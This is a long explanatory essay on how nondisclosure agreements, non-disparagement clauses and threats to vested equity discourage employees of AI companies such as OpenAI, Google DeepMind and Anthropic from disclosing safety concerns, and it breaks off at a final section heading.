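# Silence at AI Companies: How Retaliation, Nondisclosure Agreements and Equity Threats Suppress Warranted Disclosure

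## The choice facing an AI company employee who sees a danger

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by someone inside an organisation, either to colleagues who can act or to outsiders such as a regulator or a newspaper. The term has only recently been applied to AI companies. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign lasting promises not to criticise it or lose shares they had already earned (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). A few weeks later, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. California's *SB 53*, signed in September 2025, now protects some AI employees who report dangers.

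In a hypothetical case, a researcher works at a private AI company in California. The company has published a safety framework that lists the dangers it promises to test for before releasing a model, including the ability to plan and carry out cyberattacks. Two days after a release, she looks for the cyberattack test results because she needs them for something else, and finds that nobody ran the test. According to the public release notes, the model completed the company's safety evaluations. She doesn't know why the test is missing. A manager may have decided, perhaps correctly, that last month's test of an earlier version was good enough, or the company may have skipped the test to meet the launch date.

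Insiders have reported something similar. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports people in her position, lists among its cases anonymous accounts from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety evaluations of its flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than the ones it released. AIWI took these accounts from public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

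### Who she can tell

Her options, from the narrowest reach to the widest, are roughly these:

1. Her manager, who may know the reason and may also be the person who made the decision.
2. The company's internal hotline. SB 53 requires large developers to run a channel for anonymous reports. The company must update the reporter every month and give its officers and directors a summary every quarter, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Channels differ in scope: the one that Anthropic described when it published its policy takes only suspected breaches of its own safety framework, AIWI found.
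3. A board member or board committee. Directors can overrule executives, and the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), part of a survey of AI companies, lists them among the recipients that a reporting policy can name.
4. An outside evaluator, meaning an organisation that tests the company's models before release. Its staff would understand the problem at once, though they may have signed confidentiality terms of their own.
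5. A regulator. OpenAI tells its employees that they have the right to report to government agencies, among them the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets. An official can investigate without publishing anything.
6. A journalist, who can check the story and leave out dangerous detail, but who also decides what to print.
7. A public post under her own name, which reaches competitors and attackers along with everyone else. She cannot take it back.

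She can also say nothing, which reaches nobody and, for a while at least, costs her nothing.

People who speak up mostly seem to start near the top of this list. In all six cases of named insiders that AIWI has documented, the person tried internal channels first. These concerns all eventually became public, so the cases exclude anyone who told a manager and was satisfied with the answer. A reporter writing in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* similarly says that sources usually come to the press as a last resort, after raising a concern informally and then failing with an official channel.

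A disclosure that reaches fewer people is not always legally safer. A protected disclosure is one for which the law shields the reporter from retaliation, based on its content, its recipient and the reporter's reasonable belief. Under SB 53, the recipient must be the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list excludes outside evaluators and journalists, so an employee can be safer writing to the Attorney General than speaking privately to an evaluator she trusts.

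### Two errors

An employee who sees a danger can err by staying silent or by disclosing it. A disclosure is warranted if its benefit to the public exceeds its harm, not counting any harm to the person who makes it. Her salary and friendships therefore don't affect whether her disclosure is warranted, although they strongly affect whether she makes it. Underdisclosure is the failure to make warranted disclosures. A mistaken disclosure does more harm than good because the person who made it misjudged its value.

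| | She speaks | She stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking would do more good than harm | Warranted disclosure. The company has to run the test, finds a dangerous ability and fixes the safeguards. | Underdisclosure (error). The model stays on sale with an ability that nobody outside knows about. |
| Speaking would do more harm than good | Mistaken disclosure (error). Her post shows attackers which safeguard nobody checked, or starts a scare over a test that an equivalent one had replaced. | Justified silence. The substitute test was sound and the public loses nothing. |

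The same discovery can fall in different rows depending on what she says and to whom. Telling the Attorney General that the test never ran doesn't help an attacker. Posting the test, with the prompts that draw out the attacks, could do real damage even if every word is true and the company is entirely at fault. So whether she should speak is best judged separately for each piece of information and each recipient.

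There are reasons to think that each error has a steady cause, and that the causes push employees in opposite directions. If employees instead made these errors at random and equally often, a rule-maker would have little to correct.

### Why personal costs favour silence

A warranted disclosure benefits everyone the danger would have affected, but the employee who makes it bears any retaliation. Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, by dismissal, demotion, blacklisting, lawsuits or other means. For her, even a small chance of it can outweigh a large benefit that goes almost entirely to strangers.

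Her contracts also give her reasons to stay silent. A nondisclosure agreement (NDA) forbids her to share the company's confidential information, and the missing test result is probably confidential. A non-disparagement clause forbids her to criticise the company, even if she uses only public facts or states an opinion. A court might refuse to enforce either one against a genuine whistleblower, but Bullock and Arnold point out that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage people from speaking even if the company would lose. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when people withhold lawful or desirable speech because they fear the consequences.

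The researcher also has money at stake. Much of the pay at AI companies is equity, meaning shares or promises of shares, which staff earn in instalments. Suppose she joined with restricted stock units, a common type of promised share, worth $4 million at today's price, and that a quarter of them vest, or become hers, each year. After two years she holds $2 million of vested equity and $2 million of unvested equity, which she will get only if she is still employed when each instalment falls due. If the company dismisses her, she loses the unvested half. An equity clawback takes the vested half too, by cancelling equity that an employee has already earned or forcing her to return it. OpenAI threatened this in its exit terms.

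Without a clawback she keeps her vested $2 million in equity, but she needs a buyer to turn it into cash because a private company's shares do not trade on a stock exchange. Employees usually sell through a tender offer, an organised sale of a private company's shares. Startups use these sales to keep talented staff without going public, Fortune (2025) reported. The terms vary from sale to sale. In an OpenAI sale in late 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock. Only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could take part, each could sell at most $10 million, and current employees had priority over former ones if too many wanted to sell, according to Fortune (2024). In 2026 OpenAI bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain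 uncertain*.

Leaving on bad terms can therefore hurt the researcher even if she keeps all her vested equity. She may get lower priority in the next sale, or its rules may exclude her. The company doesn't have to threaten her, because reading the terms of the last sale is enough to make her wonder how she would be treated in the next one.

A stock-market listing weakens the financial pressure to stay silent but does not remove it. Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 that it had closed its public offering, at $83 a share, so its staff no longer depend on company tender offers to find a buyer. Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* reports that they could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, and that after that most must fix each sale in advance under a written trading plan. However, unvested shares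 still depend on keeping the job, and a damaging revelation still lowers the value of the shares that the employee and her colleagues hold. About 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion between them, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That is an average of about $44 million each, though the earliest hires probably raise it a lot. OpenAI was still unlisted in December 2026, so tender offers still matter there.

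### Why the number of insiders favours speech

People can also disclose too much, even without malice or bribery. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical group of scientists who have accidentally made an HIV strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think that publishing the discovery is too dangerous. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and soon the details are widely known. The majority could not prevent this because any member could act alone.

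The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can act alone. Whoever is most optimistic about the act decides whether it happens, so harmful acts happen too often. Suppose ten colleagues know about the missing test, a public post about it would do harm, and each colleague has an independent one in ten chance of wrongly concluding that it would help. Each has good judgement by most standards, yet the chance that at least one gets it wrong is about 65%. Bostrom and colleagues stress that everyone in their model wants the common good and nobody's estimate is biased towards action. The bias comes only from each person's ability to act alone, and it grows with the size of the group.

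*The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* proposes that when any one of several people could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, for instance by imagining how a majority of them would vote. But it also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of American decisions on Vietnam, although most of his peers with access would presumably have voted against it. The paper concedes that where a group already leans against acting alone, its principle would make that worse. It also admits that the principle might have done badly if people had followed it throughout history, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, builds on that admission.

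That concession is important for AI companies, because the personal costs described above are a lean of this kind. The curse is strongest when people err independently, since each extra insider is then another chance of a mistake. But the ten colleagues signed much the same contract, hold the same kind of equity and answer to the same executives, so whatever deters one of them from speaking will probably deter several. An eleventh colleague who knows about the test therefore adds less protection against silence than a simple head count would suggest, though it would be hard to measure how much less.

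### What outsiders cannot see

A general rule of discretion can do harm because outsiders mostly can't find the missing test on their own. The public learns about a company's internal tests from what the company publishes, and in 2024 companies published little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, cites an index that scored 14 large developers. On average, they received 47% for openness about risks and 31% for openness about what they did to reduce them. Transformer's reporter thinks whistleblowers are likely the only way for the public and regulators to learn whether companies really apply their voluntary safety standards. Some dangers may also arise while a company is using a model internally, before it releases anything outsiders can examine.

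Outside evaluators and mandatory reports help, but they might not catch the invented case. The evaluator may not have been responsible for running that test, and the release notes already contain the false statement. Catching it would require looking at the internal records, which only employees can do.

The other difficulty is that many of the harms people fear from AI break no law. Bommasani and colleagues describe a situation almost exactly like the researcher's, in which a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. This may clearly create a risk without breaking any law. Bullock and Arnold consider a more serious case, in which a company finds that its model can carry out devastating cyberattacks, adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Even then, they call the illegality "highly uncertain".

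Both texts predate SB 53, which has narrowed the gap. Large developers must now publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, so skipping a test the company promised in its framework may well be illegal in California. But a company can leave a test out of its framework, or run it and read an alarming result as reassuring. In those cases the researcher's protection depends on her job. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act covers any employee who reports a breach of it, but where no law is broken it covers only those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

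Companies can fairly reply that their employees also know things that should stay private, such as trade secrets and the details of security weaknesses, and that an overly broad whistleblower protection law could let a disgruntled employee take technical secrets to a competitor without penalty. Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, accept that point.

It is still unsettled whether underdisclosure or mistaken disclosure does more harm, and for what information. The bare fact that a company skipped a test may call for a different answer from the contents of the test, the design of the model or an employee's opinion of her bosses. Where underdisclosure does more harm, the rule should make speaking easier and safer, but where mistaken disclosure does, it should require a second person to judge the information before the employee makes it public.

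## How exit terms can put vested equity at risk

At most technology companies, if the researcher who found the missing test resigned, she would lose her $2 million of unvested equity and keep the $2 million that had already vested. At OpenAI she might lose both, according to a report by the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper on 17 May 2024. Piper described an exit agreement that banned criticism of OpenAI for life, in a passage that Willison (2024) reproduced on his blog. Even admitting the agreement existed would break it, and anyone who refused to sign, or signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity. The California employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes called a threat of this kind "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

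On 22 May Vox published a second report and the documents behind it. The threat came from the combination of a long founding agreement and an exit form that people received only when they left.

### How the documents worked together

OpenAI's staff held units rather than ordinary shares. The units carried a right to part of any future profits and were issued by a management company that had a stake in a holding company called Aestas, LLC. The rules for the units are in OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), dated 10 April 2023. By default, a quarter of the units vested on the first anniversary and the rest vested monthly over the next three years.

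A departing employee kept her vested units only if she signed a general release within 60 days, giving up her legal claims against the company. If she missed the deadline, her vested units were reduced to zero as of the day she left, and she had to return any payments she had received on them since leaving.

A new employee who read this clause would probably not have worried about it. Companies often ask departing employees for a release of claims, and giving up the right to sue does not mean giving up the right to criticise. But the agreement also required the release to be in a form "acceptable to the Company". It listed a few rights that OpenAI could not make her give up, such as claims about events after her departure, but freedom of speech was not among them. She could perhaps have submitted a plain release drafted by her own lawyer on time, but OpenAI could have called it unacceptable,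 and she would have had to fight over the wording with her vested equity at stake.

Vox also published the exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to a departing employee. A covering letter repeated the 60-day condition, and the release that came with it went well beyond legal claims:

- In return for signing, the employee kept her vested units and got nothing else. Companies that want silence from a leaver usually pay for it with severance.
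- She gave up claims for retaliation and whistleblowing, along with the more usual ones.
- She had to keep the terms secret forever from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and close family. If one of them talked, she was liable.
- She could not make disparaging statements to any third party in a way likely to harm OpenAI's reputation. This had no end date.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could recover the equity from her, as well as its legal fees.
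- The offer became void if she did not sign within seven days.

An employee who refused to sign could lose her units after 60 days, and one who signed could still lose them at any time in her life if she criticised the company or mentioned the agreement.

Under the release's exceptions, the researcher could still give information to a state or federal agency, and the ban on criticism did not cover rights that employees cannot legally waive. So she could have signed and still told an agency about the missing test, but she could not have told a newspaper. She would also have waived any money from OpenAI that an agency's case might win for her. Later in 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements.

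The two deadlines made it harder to get advice. The holding company's agreement allowed 60 days, but the release form lapsed after seven, so from the eighth day a departing employee needed OpenAI to issue a new one while the longer deadline kept running. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the second Vox report, in which Piper found the seven-day limit in two cases and noted how little time it left to find an outside lawyer. In emails Vox saw, one employee asked for another week, and a company representative answered that the release had to be signed within seven days. The company warned another, who had asked for two more weeks, that not signing could affect the equity. Most people signed under this pressure.

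OpenAI could argue that this was not a clawback. According to the covering letter, the 60-day condition came from the agreements under which employees had received their units. On that view, the equity had always been conditional, and "vested" meant less at OpenAI than it does elsewhere. This may be right as a matter of contract. It is much harder to defend turning a release of claims into a lifetime ban on criticism, because a recruit could not have foreseen that from the words "general release".

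### Who signed, and what Altman knew

| Document | Date | Signed by |
|---|---|---|
| Holding company agreement, with the power to cancel units | 10 April 2023 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, three times |
| Exit letter, with the 60-day condition | 2024 | Diane Yoon, who ran human resources, and Jason Kwon, as general counsel |
| Release, with the ban on criticism | 2024 | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer |

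The day after the first Vox report, Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. According to Business Insider, he wrote that he had not known about it and should have, and that the company had never clawed back anyone's vested equity. Four days later, Vox published the 2023 agreement with his signatures on it.

Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took the documents to suggest that Altman knew. They are strong evidence that he had the chance to know, but a bit weaker as evidence that he did. The cancellation clause comes about fifty pages into the agreement, and chief executives sign long documents they haven't read closely. Even a careful reader of the agreement would have learned only that OpenAI could cancel the units of someone who did not sign a release. The ban on criticism was in a different document, which bore Lightcap's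 name.

The holding company's rules included the power to cancel equity, and two senior executives signed letters that applied it, so the threat was not just a stray sentence in an old template. Kwon told staff, in a message that Vox obtained, that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. Yet the exit letter he signed states the condition in one plain sentence.

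Altman's other claim, that OpenAI never took anyone's vested equity, has held up better. The company soon repeated it in writing, and the best-known person to refuse the exit terms kept his units.

### What OpenAI withdrew

On 23 May 2024 OpenAI sent its former employees a memo, which CNBC saw and described in a report carried by NBC Bay Area. OpenAI acknowledged that departing employees might have heard that they had to sign a release with a non-disparagement clause to keep their vested units. It said it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also promised not to enforce the non-disparagement clauses, or the non-solicitation clauses, which limit contact with the company's staff and customers. A spokesperson said the company would remove non-disparagement from its standard exit papers.

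The spokesperson said OpenAI would release former employees from non-disparagement "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. In the standard release only the employee made this promise, so the exception did not affect ordinary leavers. Mutual clauses are usually negotiated, and the people who can negotiate tend to be senior or in a dispute with the company. OpenAI had a reasonable ground for keeping these clauses, because ending them on both sides would have removed a protection the former employee had bargained for. But the exception may also mean that some of those who had seen the most still could not criticise the company. The statement did not include the number of people affected.

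The memo may not have been binding, because the release required both sides to sign any amendment, and a letter from OpenAI alone might not count. But in practice, a company that tells people in writing that it won't enforce a promise would struggle to sue one of them for relying on that statement.

The memo left larger gaps. Its promises, as CNBC reported them, did not cover sales of units. About sales, OpenAI told Vox only that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it did not expect this to change. The duty to protect confidential information also stayed in place, so disclosing the missing test result would still have been prohibited.

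### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in 2024. When he refused to sign the exit papers, their terms were not yet public, and he had good reason to take the threat to his vested equity seriously.

Kokotajlo explained himself in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, which a user called simeon_c had started by proposing that funders compensate him. He wrote that he was still under the confidentiality duties he had accepted on joining but had taken on no new ones. He called the units "the equity I gave up" and guessed that they had made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. When another user asked him to clarify the figure, he said it meant that the family had $15 left for every $85 it gave up.

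Accounts of the equity's value differ. TIME put it at approximately $2 million, and a figure of about $1.7 million also circulates. Rounding could explain most of the gap, and because OpenAI's units had no public market price, any figure depends on which private sale is used to value them. Someone may also have reported the family's total wealth as the value of the stake, since the total would be $2 million if the equity was worth $1.7 million and made up 85% of it. Either way, he was risking most of what the family had.

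Daniel Kokotajlo confirmed in May 2024 that he still had his vested equity, according to the Wikipedia article *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*. TIME's wording, that refusing the exit terms "would have cost him" the money, suggests a loss that never happened. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that later interviewed him, more accurately describes him as having risked millions of dollars.

He wrote that he wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI in the future and wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. So he risked most of his family's wealth for a freedom he had no immediate use for. Most people would not do that, and the exit papers came when refusing looks least worthwhile. Someone who already knows of a specific danger has a strong reason not to sign, but a person who is only uneasy has a week to decide and may not realise until a year later that something she saw was important.

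The terms were unusual enough that one participant in the same discussion assumed Kokotajlo must be talking about unvested equity, since people normally lose that by quitting but don't lose vested equity for declining to sign something. The participant later added a correction that OpenAI's terms were "unusually brutal". Another suggested that donors pay for a lawsuit instead of compensating people one at a time, because a ruling against the threat would protect every former employee, including those no donor knew about, and wouldn't let OpenAI keep the money.

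### Why a threat works even if nobody carries it out

Suppose the researcher has $2 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company will cancel it if she speaks. Her expected loss from speaking is 10% of $2 million, or $200,000. This is true even if the company has privately decided never to cancel anything, because she has to act on her own estimate.

The threat will keep her quiet unless she thinks cancellation is very unlikely. If she would give up $20,000 of her own money to warn the public, which is generous, she will speak only when she puts the chance below 1%. If a reassuring post from the chief executive lowers her estimate from 10% to 2%, her expected loss is still $40,000, so she stays quiet.

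Expected loss also understates the problem for someone whose wealth is mostly equity. Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, so losing a given sum hurts far more when it is nearly everything the person owns. Suppose that the $2 million is 85% of her wealth, as in Kokotajlo's case, which makes her total about $2.35 million. On this assumption, the 10% risk leaves her as well off as having 2.35 × 0.15^0.1, or about $1.95 million, for certain. She should therefore be willing to pay roughly $400,000 to remove the risk, twice the expected loss. The exact number depends on the assumption, but anyone who dislikes risk would pay more than $200,000.

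People normally correct an exaggerated fear by watching what happens to others. If ten colleagues had criticised OpenAI and kept their units, the eleventh would have worried less. But the secrecy clause barred people who had signed from even mentioning that the agreement existed, and because most people signed, there were few refusals to show how OpenAI would respond. OpenAI's statement that it never clawed back any equity, even if true, is therefore weak evidence of how much the threat deterred people. As Gizmodo pointed out, a company can silence people with a threat that it never carries out. If everybody complies, the company never has to decide whether to act on it.

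It is harder to say how many people the threat silenced. Piper's first report began with the observation that nobody who had worked at OpenAI was talking after several prominent resignations. Loyalty or ordinary confidentiality could explain some of that silence. The threat also did not stop everyone. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's team on long-term risks, publicly criticised its safety culture on 17 May, and the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger posted her own concerns on 22 May, a day before the memo.

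### Other ways to reach the equity

Cancelling vested units was the most direct of OpenAI's several powers over equity. After one former employee declined the first set of papers and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped telling him it could cancel his equity and instead told him it could prevent him from selling it, according to the second Vox report. The table compares the main powers for someone with the researcher's holdings.

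| Power | When it applies | What it costs her |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested equity | She refuses the release or breaks it, or the company removes her on certain grounds | $2 million |
| Ending vesting | She leaves, for whatever reason | The unvested $2 million |
| Buying her out at market value | Whenever the company chooses, once she has left | Any later rise in the price |
| Excluding her from a tender offer | The company decides, sale by sale | Cash, until another sale admits her or the company goes public |

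**Removal on certain grounds.** The 2023 agreement let OpenAI reduce a person's vested equity to zero if it had removed them on one of a few listed grounds. Vox described this power more broadly, as covering any employee OpenAI dismissed. But one of the listed grounds was a good-faith finding that keeping the person as a member would be "materially adverse" to the company's interests, and an executive could easily hold that belief sincerely about a public critic. The promise in the 2024 memo not to cancel vested units would cover this case too.

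**Exclusion from sales.** Under the 2023 agreement, the company that managed Aestas decided who could take part in each tender offer, at what price, and for how many units. Employees also could not transfer units to anyone without consent, so anyone OpenAI left out had no other buyer. She would still own the units, so Altman's statement that nobody had lost vested equity would still be literally true. Vox made this objection at the time. Exclusion is also easier to hide than cancellation. A company that cancels someone's units has to tell her, but if it leaves her out of a sale it can cite a neutral rule, and she may never find out whether her criticism had anything to do with it.

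**Forced repurchase.** OpenAI could also buy out a former employee at any time for cash at fair market value. If it buys the researcher's units for $2 million and the price later triples, a colleague who kept the same number of units has $6 million. A holder who expects the price to fall would be glad to sell, so repurchase hurts the people who are most optimistic about the company's value. A safety critic could easily be one of them, since she may think the technology is dangerous because it will be so powerful.

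**Unvested equity** gives a company leverage without an unusual contract. If the researcher's original $4 million grant followed the 2023 vesting schedule, she would get nothing if she left after eleven months and $1 million if she left after twelve. After that, each further month in the job would be worth about $83,000 on top of her salary. Someone who discovers a problem early in her first year has an obvious reason to wait.

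OpenAI has since shortened the waiting period for new staff's equity to six months and then dropped it, as Fortune (2025) reported in December. A recruit who quits over safety in her third month can now leave with some equity. Anthropic still had a six-month wait in September 2026, according to Jacob Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned after four months and forfeited all his equity.

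The sums have also grown. OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. A few very large awards raise that average, but it still makes the $2 million in the example look ordinary for someone who has worked there a couple of years.

In July 2026, two years after the memo, the researcher Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months and posted the next morning that the leading AI companies were overvalued. He advised former colleagues to sell their shares in a tender offer if they could. He had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he could not sell until the company had gone public and a further waiting period had passed, according to *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026). Most of his savings therefore depended on the valuation he was criticising.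 He apparently did not fear that OpenAI would take the shares away, although such criticism would have been reckless under the 2024 release.

However, Ho's complaint was about money, and he was starting a business that sells data to AI companies, so his case isn't closely comparable to a warning about danger. Nobody had threatened him, but he couldn't sell his shares, and he also said he kept thinking about them and worrying about what would happen to them.

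## Lifetime bans on criticism and broad confidentiality clauses

OpenAI asked for its ban on criticism as people were leaving, so it used their vested equity as leverage. A company can avoid needing such leverage by putting the ban in the papers a recruit signs before her first day. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that some Google DeepMind staff in London signed such a ban, and that many had to accept it to get the job. A recruit in that position will nearly always sign, because she badly wants the job and has no plans to use the right she is giving up.

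### How to read a contract for what it forbids

A document's title doesn't show whether the document restricts speech. The regulator of solicitors in England and Wales counts a secrecy clause inside a longer agreement as an NDA, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. A ban on criticism can appear in an offer letter, a confidentiality agreement, a severance agreement or the rules of a share scheme. Someone who wants to know what she has promised should gather all of these and ask six questions about each.

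In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that protects workers' right to act together, ruled on severance terms that a Michigan hospital had offered to staff it was laying off. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer quotes part of the terms.

1. Who makes the promise, and whom does it protect? Only the hospital's employee promised not to disparage. The promise protected the hospital, its parent, its affiliates and everyone who worked for any of them. At a subsidiary of a large group, a clause like this would forbid criticism of businesses the employee has never worked in.
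2. How long does it last? The hospital's clause applied "at all times hereafter", which means for life. Contracts can also get there by giving no end date. A duty of confidentiality at least has a natural end, since Hrdy and Seaman, in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, tie its length to whether the information is still secret. An opinion never expires in that way.
3. Does it cover opinions and public facts? The hospital's clause reached any public statement that "could disparage or harm the image" of the employer. Repeating a true newspaper story could break it.
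4. Does it exempt protected disclosures? Weak exemptions are easy to mistake for strong ones. The hospital's secrecy term let employees speak if a court or agency compelled them, which doesn't help someone who wants to approach the agency herself.
5. Is the clause itself secret? British settlement agreements often keep their own terms confidential, along with the sum paid and the complaint behind it, according to Linklaters' *NDAs*. A person bound by such terms can't even explain why she is refusing to comment.
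6. What does a breach cost? The company may be able to dismiss her, demand money back, recover its legal fees or ask for an order that silences her. Some contracts fix a sum for each breach, which spares the company from having to prove that it lost anything. The contract may also send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court.

### The Google DeepMind clause

Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, resigned in October 2026 over Google's military work. On 21 October he posted on X the non-disparagement clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever", which would include opinions, and that it had no exemption for protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The press accounts mention no fixed penalty or link to equity,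 which suggests that the threat was an ordinary lawsuit.

On the same day Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned too, and that in principle she could never criticise Google for the rest of her life. She objected to a classified AI deal with the Pentagon and to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract that Google and Amazon hold with the Israeli government, both of which were already public. Her own work was on electricity grids. In her resignation letter, which Biddle (2026) quotes in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, she mostly gave her judgement that the technology will do net harm in the present world. The non-disparagement clause forbade nearly all of these criticisms, though an NDA would have covered very few of them.

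Her interview led other staff in Britain to check their contracts, and some found the same clause. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, where some posted an emoji that refers to Orwell's *1984*. Two employees spoke anonymously to The Washington Post, which reviewed one of the contracts. One of the employees said that the public often learns about harms only when insiders speak out, NDTV reported.

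Staff had to check their contracts, which is in a way a point in Google's favour. They can't have been afraid all along of a clause they had forgotten, so the chilling effect before October was probably smaller than the wording suggests. But a person who finds something alarming is likely to read her contract before she speaks, and she would have found a lifetime ban with no exemptions.

Google responded in two steps. On 30 October an executive told staff internally that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and dropped the part that applied after employment ended. The result depends on when a person signed:

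| | Criticising Google while employed | Criticising Google after leaving |
|---|---|---|
| UK staff who signed the old clause | Forbidden | Forbidden on paper, though Google says it won't enforce the ban |
| New hires | Apparently still forbidden | Allowed |

Staff also want Google to amend the existing contracts. Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026) points out that promising not to use a term is different from removing it. Google, like OpenAI after its 2024 memo, would struggle to sue someone who had relied on its assurance. But under English law a company can usually withdraw such a promise for the future if it gives reasonable notice. A researcher who leaves in 2030 would need to know that the assurance existed, prove what the executive had said and check that it hadn't been withdrawn. If Google doesn't intend to use the clause, amending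 the old contracts would only require some paperwork.

As at OpenAI, the duty of confidentiality stayed in place. Under Kirsch's agreement, the researcher could now resign and call the company's safety culture poor, but she still couldn't safely tell a newspaper about the missing test.

The order of events also matters for judging internal channels. Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal protected disclosure in September and nothing changed. Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that Google told the BBC it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation. Yet the executive's assurance came nine days after the clause became public. The new terms for recruits may already have been on their way, since "recently" doesn't fix a date, but the assurance looks like a response to the protest. *The Google Whistleblower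 Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) describes it as Google backing down.

### What Anthropic withdrew in 2024

Anthropic had a milder version of the problem. At the end of June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that he had private information that Anthropic had asked some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. A few days later, Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States.

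McCandlish wrote that the routine use of non-disparagement agreements conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing these terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. He said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose that, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear on this point. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the clause against former employees who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

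Letting people reveal that they had signed was probably the most useful of these promises, because outsiders can then discount a former employee's silence. The promise not to enforce was narrower than Google's later one, which covers any criticism after leaving. McCandlish's wording covers safety, so a former employee who criticized, say, the company's treatment of staff would have had less protection. In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar commitment to its safety policy, stating that any non-disparagement clause it offered would leave people free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause existed.

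None of this would have come out when it did without Habryka's post, because the people best placed to reveal the terms had signed agreements that seemed to forbid it.

### Meta and Sarah Wynn-Williams

The promises from Google and Anthropic leave open what happens when a company does enforce such a clause. Meta did so in 2025.

Sarah Wynn-Williams was a director of public policy at Facebook, now Meta, until the company dismissed her in 2017. She signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*, which accused senior executives of sexual harassment and of helping the Chinese government design censorship tools. Meta called the book a mix of old claims and false accusations, and took her to arbitration under the severance agreement.

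On 12 March, the day after the book came out, an emergency arbitrator found that Meta was likely to win its claim that she had broken the contract. He ordered her to stop promoting the book, to stop making critical or disparaging remarks about Meta, and to halt further publication as far as she could. The interim order did not address whether the book was accurate, which hardly matters for a claim under a non-disparagement clause.

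The order did not bind her publisher, so the book stayed on sale and became a bestseller. The clause failed to keep her allegations from the public, but it did stop her from defending them in interviews while Meta was free to dispute them. She testified to a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025, and Meta denied her testimony too.

In September 2025 the British MP Louise Haigh told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams was close to bankruptcy and faced a $50,000 penalty each time she broke the order. Meta replied that the figure came from the agreement she had signed voluntarily, and that she had not had to pay anything so far. If each critical interview counts as one breach, forty interviews would lead to $2 million in penalties, as much as the vested equity in the researcher's case.

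The case is only a partial guide to the DeepMind clause, because Wynn-Williams agreed to her terms in a severance deal after a dispute, and an American arbitrator applied them. A British court might well treat a clause from a joining contract less favourably. Still, the case shows that a large technology company will sometimes spend money to enforce a years-old promise of silence, and that an order can come within a day of publication. Liguori's fear was therefore reasonable. She told Breese that she had always been ready for Google to dismiss her, but that being sued by it was "different".

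### Why a clause that is probably void still deters

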